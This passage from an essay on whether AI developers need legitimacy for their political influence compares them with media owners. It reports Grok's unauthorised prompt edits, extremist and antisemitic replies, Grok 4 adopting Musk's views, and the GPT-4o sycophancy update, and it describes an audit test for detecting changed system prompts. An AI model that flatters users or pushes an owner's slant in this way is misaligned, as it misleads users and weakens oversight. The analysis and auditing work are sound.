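Newspapers are less open than their endorsements suggest. The Sun's readers could see that it supported Labour, but not which stories the editor had dropped that week or whether an owner's business interests had affected the choice. O'Neill's proposed disclosure of interests would help readers judge the owner's influence, but it would not show them which stories were dropped.

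Defenders of AI developers can add that outsiders can test an assistant for slant more easily than they can test an editor. If a newspaper puts a Conservative minister's expenses on the front page, nobody can rerun that week with a Labour minister to see whether the story would have moved to page nine. If asked, the editor will probably say he would have treated both the same, and he may sincerely believe it. With an assistant, a researcher can change only the minister's party and repeat the question a thousand times.

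This is a strong reply, but it helps researchers much more than users. One person rarely asks enough questions to notice a pattern, and asking the assistant whether it is biased only gets another answer from the same source. Her impression is also unreliable. The Transmitter describes experiments in which people often called flattering models "objective" or "fair" even when the models echoed their views. A conservative could test ChatGPT for an hour, get conservative answers because of what she had told it, and conclude that it is neutral.

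Researchers who test assistants depend on the developer's cooperation. Anyone can keep old copies of The Sun and count its stories about each party, but a company can change or withdraw a model, and the version that researchers reach through an API may behave differently from the app. The ease of testing assistants is therefore a good reason to require developers to allow it, including on the consumer product with its memory turned on, and doesn't excuse a developer that refuses.

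### Disclosure or authorisation

When older persuaders haven't been open, people have mostly demanded openness or a ban, as the rules on advertising show. Few people would respond to an anonymous pamphlet by demanding that pamphleteers be elected. The same remedies fit AI assistants. A law could forbid secret political instructions in system prompts, or require companies to disclose any they use. It could also require developers to test for slants they don't know about, report what they find, and correct a model that doesn't behave as they promised.

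Authorisation would do little to solve any of these problems. If voters elected a board to write ChatGPT's rules, its members could still hide an instruction, overlook a slant in the training data, or approve a rule that the model failed to follow. Citizens would need the same tests and disclosures to find out.

The experiments on warnings raise a harder problem. If people can't resist a slant even when they know about it, the developer has met O'Neill's condition of a known source, but Dworkin's and Scanlon's excuses still fail because people aren't properly weighing the reasons they hear. The developer would then have to reduce the slant itself, which requires deciding what an unslanted answer is. Anthropic asks for several perspectives where people lack an empirical or moral consensus, so someone has to decide whether there is a consensus on the death penalty, immigration or the treatment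 of animals. If Anthropic published all of those decisions and its reasons, people who disagreed could still ask why the decisions were Anthropic's to make. This demand for legitimacy arises from the company's discretion, so a completely transparent developer would face it too.

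## Control from a single point

A company's discretion over its assistant would matter less if many people had to agree to each change. A newspaper owner usually needs that kind of agreement. To campaign every day for lower immigration, he needs an editor to set the line, reporters to find stories and columnists to argue the case, and any of them can refuse, leak the instruction or resign. At an AI company, one person with the right access can add a sentence to a system prompt and affect every conversation that uses it.

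A new model version takes longer because the company has to train and test it, but it also reaches all users at once. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people excessively until OpenAI withdrew it. The clearest political changes involve Grok, partly because it replies to users in public on X, the social network that Elon Musk owns along with xAI.

### Grok in May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that answers posts on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that xAI later said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk has promoted. It did so in reply to questions about a baseball player's statistics and a picture of a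 dog. When users complained, Grok apologised and returned to the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

This lasted a few hours. xAI restored the old prompt, called the change unauthorised, and said that whoever made it had got around the company's code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

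The edit may have affected Grok's answers on other subjects too. On May 15, Grok's output cast doubt on whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. The temporary prompt reportedly included an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives, and The Decoder suggests that Grok applied it to the Holocaust, probably without anyone intending it to.

In a similar incident in February, X users discovered that Grok was avoiding naming Musk and Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI admitted that an instruction had caused this, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and removed the instruction. But in April, Grok's answers about the two men were still milder than before, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The company may have been influencing the answers in some other way, such as fine-tuning, which published prompts would not reveal.

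### Grok in July 2025

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend, according to PolitiFact, the company told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Users soon noticed a change. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" (Fortune, 2025).

At about 11 p.m. on July 7, a separate software update brought back some old instructions. One described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people, and another was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening, after the update had been live for 16 hours, and apologised three days later, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said the old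 instructions had led Grok to echo extremist posts.

That explanation seems incomplete, because some antisemitic answers appeared before the July 7 update. The weekend before, a user suggested that a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, and Grok agreed and named Jewish executives. Grok had earlier criticised myths about Jewish control of Hollywood, according to MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*. That weekend's instructions are a more likely cause of the change, and xAI removed the one about political incorrectness on July 8.

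xAI's promise to publish its prompts had not worked well either. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the sentence about offending people, which xAI blamed for the episode, was missing from the history of its published prompts. He recommended that the company publish every new prompt automatically.

Grok 4, which xAI released that week, depended on its owner in a different way. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. When AFP asked whether humans should colonise Mars, Grok 4 looked up Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main answer. xAI acknowledged the problem and adjusted the prompt. If xAI's explanation is right, the model had inferred from its own name whose opinion to give, without anyone telling it to.

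People caught the May and July changes quickly because the answers were bizarre and anyone on X could read them. A subtler instruction affecting private conversations could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Changes that followed the owner's complaints

xAI described the worst answers as mistakes, but other changes matched what Musk had publicly asked for. In one case, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix this by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

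To test whether there was a pattern, The New York Times put 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey organisation to Grok, using system prompts that xAI had published at different times. With the May prompt, Grok declined to answer when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk complained when Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. A version of Grok for businesses, which lacked these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

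By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The owner could evidently change the model's politics in hours, but could not control the changes precisely.

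Evidence from 2026 is less direct. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports scores for Grok's answers about abortion in February and July, on a scale where 10 is the most favourable to legal abortion. In February, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users, counting only answers that took a position. In July, Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with the same kind of user, but still gave strongly conservative users the answers they would like. An overall average would have hidden this change, because it fell only from 5.10 to 4.72 when refusals counted as neutral. The study can't show whether xAI intended the change, and nobody can repeat the February test because Grok 3 is no longer available.

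Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, takes central control further. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, whereas Grok writes Grokipedia and increasingly both suggests and approves the changes. If Musk were using Grokipedia to help his allies, its biographies of them should be slanted in their favor.

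Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used software to estimate the political leaning of 1,614 American politicians' biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Nine in ten biographies of Republicans sounded more conservative on Grokipedia. But the most liberal politicians' biographies sounded more liberal there, and Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent money showed no clear extra shift. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grokipedia's model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Musk controls the encyclopedia, but this pattern doesn't look like favouritism towards his candidates.

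### What media owners can do

Owners of newspapers and television stations can also impose their wishes quickly. In March 2018, Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the largest owners of American television stations, had local news presenters across the country read almost the same script, which accused other media of publishing false stories and pushing their own agendas. Viewers trusted these presenters as local journalists and had no reason to think a head office had written their words.

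But Sinclair needed the presenters' cooperation, and its staff leaked the plan. CNN obtained internal documents and reported on the script before many stations had aired it. A producer in Nebraska resigned, and a station in Wisconsin didn't air the script. The website Deadspin then edited the recordings together so that dozens of presenters seemed to speak in unison, and millions of people watched the video.

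In October 2024, two newspaper owners stopped their papers from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. Patrick Soon-Shiong, who owns the Los Angeles Times, told its editorial board on October 11 that the paper would not make an endorsement. Mariel Garza, who ran the editorial page, resigned because she was "not okay with us being silent", according to CJR's *Los Angeles Times editorials editor resigns after owner blocks presidential endorsement* (2024). Two more board members then resigned.

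The Washington Post's editorial board had already drafted its endorsement of Harris when Jeff Bezos blocked it, less than two weeks before the election (Folkenflik 2024, *Over 200,000 subscribers flee 'Washington Post' after Bezos blocks Harris endorsement*). Several columnists resigned, and two writers left the editorial board but stayed at the paper. By Election Day, more than 300,000 digital subscribers, over 12% of the total, had cancelled, according to NPR's *Bezos' changes at 'Washington Post' lead to mass subscription cancellations* (2025). In February 2025, Bezos announced that the opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets, and another wave of readers left.

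Neither owner backed down. Staff and readers could make the decisions public and expensive, but they couldn't reverse them. Both 2024 decisions were vetoes, which an owner can impose alone, but Bezos needed people willing to write the articles if the Post was to argue for free markets every day. Musk didn't need writers to change what Grok told people about political violence.

### A difference in kind or in degree

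A media owner can eventually get much the same result by replacing the people who object. The political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found that local stations' coverage moved to the right and included more national politics after Sinclair bought them in 2017. This suggests that AI differs only in how fast the owner can act and how many people must cooperate.

Those differences still matter. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that even a tyrant depends on the opinion of the soldiers who enforce his orders. Anyone whose help a ruler needs might refuse, so an owner who needs nobody's help does not face that constraint. The delay at a newspaper also gives staff time to warn the public and opponents time to answer before the new editorial line is fully in place.

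But needing nobody's help is not enough to create a demand for legitimacy. A popular podcaster can change his mind about a candidate overnight and tell millions of listeners the next morning. He has no editor who might resign in protest, yet few people would say he needs authorisation. His listeners know whose opinion they are hearing, though, and can all hear that it has changed. Control from a single point is most troubling when the change is also hidden. If a developer quietly edits a prompt, users may notice nothing, and there may be no presenter or columnist to tell them.

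### What limits a developer's control

Users and businesses can change many of an assistant's defaults. A business can write its own system prompt, and a user can ask for the strongest conservative case. Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who helped write Anthropic's constitution but was speaking for himself, describes the ability to change defaults as one way to give people a say in how models behave. But someone who doesn't know that an instruction exists is unlikely to ask for the opposite, and most people probably keep the defaults.

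Developers' control is also imprecise. After the July episode, Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both left-wing answers and MechaHitler, and that he had spent several hours trying to do so with the system prompt. He blamed the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). An owner who can't reliably get the answers he wants has less power than critics might fear, but users are still poorly protected, because a failed attempt to change the model reaches as many of them as a successful one.

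AI companies also have employees who can object. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and said publicly that the company was putting products before safety. Staff are a weaker check on a change of slant, because a one-line edit may involve very few of them. xAI said an employee acting alone caused the problem in May 2025, which would mean the company needed safeguards against its own staff.

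Finally, people can go elsewhere, as the Post's subscribers did. Carlsmith thinks that competition between companies with different constitutions would be valuable, but worries that only three or four companies lead the industry. Public pressure can also work without users leaving. *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (Gold, 2026) reports that Grok became less likely to edit photographs to undress people in January 2026. This came after worldwide outrage, bans in Indonesia and Malaysia, and investigations in Britain and California. Central control helped, because it let the company change Grok's behaviour for everyone within days. But the public has to know about a problem before it can demand a correction.

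### Who may change a model

To stop one person from making an unauthorised edit, a company can require a second employee to approve any change to a prompt, keep a record that neither employee can alter, and test the new version on political questions before releasing it. Banks have long used similar rules for large payments. These checks would probably have prevented the May incident without anyone outside xAI having to approve Grok's opinions.

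Internal checks are much weaker against the owner, who can dismiss the reviewer or abolish the review. Newspapers have had this problem too. When Rupert Murdoch bought The Times in 1981, he promised the British government that independent directors would have to approve the appointment or dismissal of its editor. About a year later, the editor, Harold Evans, resigned under pressure from Murdoch.

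Carlsmith proposes that developers publish the constitution of any model in significant use and announce any change to it soon afterwards. The constitution would forbid even the company to misuse the model. If Anthropic replaced its constitution with an order to do whatever its chief executive said, the public would find out and could protest. He acknowledges that a company might hide the change, or that protests might achieve nothing. The sentence missing from xAI's published prompts shows that the first worry is realistic.

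Outsiders can partly check for themselves. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test to check for a changed system prompt from a model's answers alone. An auditor asks the same set of questions several times on each of two dates. Software represents the answers as lists of numbers and measures how similar the averages for the two dates are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the dates many times, repeating the measurement each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages as dissimilar as the real ones, the test reports a change.

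In an experiment based on Grok 4's real system prompt, the test detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in the 13 cases without a change. But it shows only that answers have changed, so someone still has to read them to see whether they have become more slanted. An auditor who ran the test every day at the 5% significance level would get about 18 false alarms a year, unless she used a stricter threshold.

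A law could make such checks harder for an owner to remove. It could require developers to record and disclose changes to how their assistants handle political questions, and to give auditors access to old versions for comparison. This would be external regulation but not external authorisation, because the company would still choose the content. Authorisation might not prevent the abuse anyway, since Sinclair's presenters read the script even though its stations all held government licences.

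The remedy for control from a single point is therefore mostly to divide the control and make its use visible. These rules still allow an owner who follows every procedure and announces the change to move the assistant to the political right or left because he prefers it. Newspaper owners have always been free to do the same with their papers. The limits on media ownership suggest that people object when one owner controls too many of the sources they rely on, and dividing control within a single company does not prevent this.

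## One voice in the conversation

No AI company owns most of the sources people rely on. A voter who asks ChatGPT about rent controls could also read a newspaper, watch the news or ask her landlord. But if she makes up her mind as soon as she has read the answer, she hasn't checked it against any of them. Having many sources in a society doesn't ensure that a person consults more than one before forming a view.

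Mill excuses private persuasion only if rivals can answer before the same audience, though they need not do so at the same moment. Someone who hears one side at breakfast and the other at work can still compare them. The complaint that a conversation has only one voice therefore matters most if people tend to stop at the first answer they get.

### From a newsstand to a single answer

How easily people can hear a second voice depends partly on how the first one reaches them.

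| What she consults | What she can see | How she hears another side |
|---|---|---|
| Newsstand | Front pages by rival editors | Picks up a second paper |
| Page of ranked links | Titles and extracts by different authors, in an order the company chose | Opens another link |
| Single answer with sources | One text, with links | Opens a source, or asks |
| Single answer without sources | One text | Asks, or goes elsewhere |

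Someone who passes five front pages may still read only The Sun, but she can see that other papers disagree with it. When she gets a single answer from an AI model, she depends on that answer to include any disagreement. If it leaves out the case against rent controls, she may not realise that anyone opposes them.

Google's AI Overviews are answers with sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) distinguishes these summaries, which draw on web pages, from chatbot answers that come from a model's memory alone. ChatGPT gives both kinds, because it searches the web for only some requests.

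### The answer bot effect

In the experiments on the search engine manipulation effect, participants could scroll down to pages that supported the other candidate. Robert Epstein and three colleagues later tested what happens when software gives people "the answer". *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports three experiments with 1,736 Americans.

The first two experiments again used the mock search engine Kadoodle and the Australian candidates Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Some participants saw a box above the results with a statement such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate". Vote manipulation power (VMP) is the growth in the favoured candidates' support. When the box and the results favoured the same candidate, VMP was 48.7%, compared with 44.1% without the box, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who saw the box opened an average of 3.35 results, compared with 4.25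 for those who didn't.

In the second experiment, with 177 people, the search results alternated between pages favoring each candidate, and only the answer box was biased. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 38.6%, or about 19 percentage points in an evenly divided group. The answer box shifted many participants' votes even though pages favoring the other candidate were on the same screen.

The third experiment removed the search results. Its 1,138 participants asked "Dyslexa", an imitation of Amazon's Alexa, about two candidates in Australia's 2019 election, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. They chose from a list of ten questions and heard scripted replies. When they asked who wanted a stronger relationship with the United States, Dyslexa named the candidate it favoured and added that his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. Participants assigned to a version favouring the other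 candidate heard the same reply with the names swapped.

| Answers heard | VMP | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|
| One | 43.8% | 4.9% |
| Four, all for one candidate | 59.5% | 23.5% |
| Four, including one for his opponent | 59.2% | 5.1% |
| Six, all for one candidate | 65.8% | 40.7% |
| Six, including one for his opponent | 50.0% | 7.1% |

A single opposing answer made the bias much harder to notice but left most of its effect on voting preference. On an 11-point scale, it reduced the shift in preference by 39% among people who heard four answers and by 16% among those who heard six.

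Control groups heard answers that alternated between the candidates, and support for each candidate changed by about 7% at most. This suggests that enough opposing answers would largely prevent the answer bot effect, which Epstein's team calls "impossible to counteract". However, Shorten's party can't make Alexa give those answers.

The experiment's conditions also strongly favoured persuasion. Participants knew almost nothing about either candidate, had no other source of information about them, and voted straight afterwards. They couldn't ask Dyslexa what the other candidate would say. In the earlier search experiments, Indian voters who already knew their candidates changed their preferences much less, and the same would probably be true here.

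### Whether people look further

People who read an AI answer seldom open its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary on 1% of visits, although 88% of summaries cited at least three sources. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

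Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the data and found that the gaps remained after they controlled for the form of the query and differences between users. They still make no causal claim, because the summaries were not randomly assigned.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment with 1,065 Americans in early 2026. A browser extension removed Google's AI summaries for some of them. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people clicked 0.61 ordinary results per search without it and 0.38 with it. According to PPC Land, a revised version of the paper puts the reduction in clicks at 39.8%. Removing the summaries didn't affect how easily people felt they could find information.

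ChatGPT sends people to other websites even less often. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied American desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and for 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit to another site from it, compared with 9.6% of the households that used Google. The comparison is rough because people use ChatGPT for different tasks and some of its answers involve no web search.

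These studies did not measure how often people seek a second opinion on politics. A woman who clicks no links may still argue about rent controls with her brother that evening. People also opened few search results before AI summaries arrived, so the summaries strengthen an existing habit.

They may also weaken the rivals themselves. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) found that AI Overviews substantially reduced the traffic English Wikipedia receives from search, relative to other language versions. Websites that depend on visitors for income may not survive a similar loss, and then society would have fewer voices too.

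### Assistants that agree with the user

A user can also stop hearing opposing views because the assistant repeats her own opinion. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them instead of giving a better answer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets on subjects such as abortion and climate change. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. These models are now old, and some of the agreement may reflect the models' own slant or the truth of the statement (for example, that climate change is dangerous) rather than flattery.

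The best-known case is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT began to endorse users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that guide fine-tuning. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

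OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. At the time, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

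Users' own ratings helped to reduce the disagreement they heard from OpenAI's assistant, an effect OpenAI didn't intend. Newspapers also give readers what they like, but each paper has to please its whole readership at once, so a reader with unusual opinions will still find something to annoy her. A sycophantic assistant can agree with each user separately, including two users who disagree with each other.

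*AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a preprint from August 2026, tested how biased information and sycophancy affect attitudes toward ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly assigned participants to AI search results that were for or against the system, in a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. The biased information strongly affected attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own. The sycophantic results differed from the neutral ones only in tone, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an assistant drops an argument because the user would dislike it.

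People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both the bias and the flattery. What someone has already heard about a subject can therefore protect her even if she asks only an assistant. The danger is greatest on obscure subjects, where the assistant's answer may be the first thing she has heard.

### What people learn from a single voice

If a single voice left people badly informed, those who research politics with a chatbot should learn less than those who search the internet themselves. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested this with 1,147 British residents in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). Participants researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5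 or a Mistral model, and others used a search engine. Before and after the research, all participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements.

Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost the same amount, and the chatbot users took 6% to 10% less time. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.02, compared with an overall improvement of 0.26 on the same scale. But the uncertainty range, −0.09 to 0.13, was wider than the range the researchers had defined in advance as negligible, so either method could still have a modest advantage.

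In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support users' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed the average results. The model could still have influenced people, because pushing some towards a claim and others away from it can leave the average unchanged.

The trials are good evidence that chatbots don't make people more ignorant of political facts, but they don't show that users saw the best arguments for each side.

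### An opponent inside the assistant

An assistant can set out several positions in one answer, which few newspaper editorials do. Gemini usually did so in the Washington Post's test. A Labour supporter who reads only Labour newspapers might find a better case for the Conservatives in an assistant's answer than in anything else she reads that week.

Developers can also build assistants that argue back. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed participants' views changed their opinions more than two other types of chatbot did. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Its second study used GPT-5.2 in either three rounds of conversation or a single message tailored to the person's reasons. Both papers suggest that conversations with AI can expose people to the disagreement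 that sycophancy removes.

### Two persuaders and one listener

If two AI persuaders argued opposite sides to the same person, their effects might cancel out. Most experiments can't show whether they do, because each participant hears only one persuader. In the American election experiment by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, for example, each participant talked to only one chatbot, which backed either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

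*Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) puts opposing campaigns before the same audience, but the audience consists of AI agents, whose opinions can drift without any campaign. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan that used two AI agents in a conversation with a human. One agent tries to persuade the human. The other raises objections and then gives way, which helps the persuader by encouraging the human to do the same.

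The closest evidence comes from the control groups, who heard Dyslexa alternate between favouring Morrison and favouring Shorten. The opposing answers roughly cancelled out, but the researchers had made them equally strong, and the same device gave both sides. Real persuaders are seldom so evenly matched, and an AI system that supplies more facts than its rival would probably still win some people over.

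Hearing both sides does more than cancel out opposing influences. On Mill's account, a voter who listens to two good arguments and keeps her original opinion has better grounds for it than she had before.

### Several positions from one speaker

An assistant that presents three positions is still a single source. Suppose each source has a 20% chance of missing an important objection to rent controls. If a voter consults three independent sources, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If one assistant describes three positions, the chance stays close to 20%, because the same model produces all three descriptions. With three assistants trained on much the same text, the chance would be somewhere in between.

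The speaker also decides which positions to include and how convincing each one sounds. An answer could give landlords and tenants a paragraph each but include only the landlords' weakest argument. A landlords' association would notice this and object, since it has an incentive to look for mistakes in the tenants' case and omissions from its own. Mill preferred hearing from real opponents to relying on summaries of their views for much the same reason.

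Preachers and authors also have an audience to themselves for a while, and people don't see that as a reason to ask them for authorisation. Their audiences usually know that other churches and books exist. But people often consult an assistant to find out what positions exist on a question, so it is harder for them to notice when one is missing.

Links to advocates on each side would help if people opened them, but few do. A developer could instead quote named advocates in the answer, so that users read the landlords' association in its own words. The developer would still choose whom to quote, as an editor chooses which letters to print, but anyone it quoted or left out could object in public.

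## Which demands the differences support

If an AI quoted landlords and tenants in their own words, the conversation would include rival voices, but it would still be private, and an owner could still rewrite the system prompt overnight. Critics of AI developers can therefore argue that these features matter more together than separately. Publishers, teachers and advertisers offer a rough test of this argument, because each has some of the features and faces some demands for legitimacy.

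### Comparing the persuaders

These ratings describe each persuader's usual form in Britain or the United States.

| Persuader | Large scale | Hard to avoid | Personalised conversation | Opaque | Control from a single point | No competing voices | What people ask it to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | That it hasn't libelled anyone |
| Broadcaster | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | A licence and, in Britain, due impartiality |
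| Public school | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | That an accountable body approved what it teaches |
| Church | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | That it doesn't put spiritual pressure on voters |
| Advertiser | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | That its claims are true and people can recognise its advertisements |
| Search engine | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | In the EU, that it doesn't favour its own services and has assessed risks to elections |
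| AI developer | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | That it obeys general laws and, in the EU, has assessed the risk of manipulation |

No single feature predicts who faces a demand for authorisation. Newspapers have scale, search engines are opaque and advertisers fully control their own messages, yet none of them needs a mandate. Being hard to avoid comes closest, because schools are hard to avoid and do face the demand, but commuters can't avoid billboards either, and billboards don't face it. A billboard takes a second to read and a competitor can rent the next one, whereas a pupil may listen to one teacher for a year in a room she can't leave. Captivity and the lack of a rival together explain the demand on schools better than captivity alone.

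That combination doesn't explain why broadcasters need authorisation, since their viewers can change channel. But schools and broadcasters both benefit from the state's power. The law requires children to go to school, and it bars everyone else from using a station's frequency. If this help is the reason they need authorisation, AI developers need it only where a government assigns their assistant to people, as El Salvador did with Grok.

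This explanation fits the table well, but many others would too, because the table has only seven rows and six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways. The explanation also describes only what people have demanded so far, and they should perhaps demand more.

A better reason to think the combination matters is that it weakens several excuses at once. When one excuse for a persuader fails, another can usually take its place. If a newspaper's owner has hidden interests, for example, rival papers can expose them. That is harder when a slant is difficult to detect, one person can change it, and opponents can't hear the conversation. Search engines are also opaque and centrally controlled, and scholars proposed public oversight of them long before ChatGPT existed. But users of assistants still have other sources and can leave fairly easily, so some excuses hold for now.

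People who accept all of this still disagree about what developers owe.

### Developers as publishers

If developers are publishers, they owe people honesty but no account of their right to speak. The best argument for this view is that someone has to decide what an assistant says about politics, and the most likely alternative to the company is the government. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government determine what AI may say. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a warning that, if AI output isn't treated as speech, a legislature could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. Government control would also harm users, who have a right to receive information.

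The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Texas officials thought large social media platforms were biased against conservatives, and the state had forbidden the platforms to remove or demote posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent the case back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the law covered. But it said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts in its main feed, much as the Miami Herald did when it chose what to print, and that governments may not try to correct the mix of private speech because they think it biased. Communications Daily (2024) reported that three justices agreed with the outcome but called this guidance "nonbinding dicta".

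An assistant writes its own sentences, so its answers may seem more expressive than a feed of other people's posts, but no person may have chosen what those answers express. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that if people decide to remove posts that support a candidate, an algorithm that finds the posts is carrying out their choice. She was less sure that the First Amendment protects a company that hands the decision itself to an AI model. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) also reads the majority opinion narrowly, as protecting mainly the choices that enforce a platform's own guidelines.

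A company that trained its assistant to oppose the death penalty, and said so in its behaviour document, would have a stronger claim to free speech than one whose assistant had picked up that opinion from Reddit. But the same deliberate control over what millions of people hear leads critics to ask who gave the company the right.

Courts have not settled whether AI output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. A federal judge in Florida let it rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were similar. Goldman criticises the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can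 Proceed* and suggests that defence lawyers will take "at this stage" as an invitation to change the judge's mind later.

She never had to decide, because the parties settled. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts still hadn't given definitive guidance. The issue has returned in lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In late November, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss such claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

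Recent rulings on social media suggest a possible compromise. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because the harm to a young user came from the product's design, regardless of its content. The judge held that *Moody* had not addressed liability for design, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. If courts apply this distinction between design and content to assistants, a developer might be liable for a feature that keeps lonely people talking all night but not for an answer that favours Labour's tax plan.

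Defenders of the publisher view also worry about liability. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the free speech organisation FIRE, recalls two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after trusting a faulty guidebook. An appeals court ruled that the publisher wasn't liable, because the threat of lawsuits would discourage authors from sharing useful knowledge. FIRE argues that developers have even more reason to be cautious than publishers, because they can't check every sentence in advance as a newspaper can. A developer might therefore make its assistant avoid whole subjects.

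That is a good reason to limit damages, but it also weakens the comparison, because an editor who never sees an article can hardly claim to have exercised judgment over it. The main objection to the publisher view is that *Moody* protects companies only from the state. The moral excuse for publishers depends on conditions that assistants often fail to meet, such as a known source.

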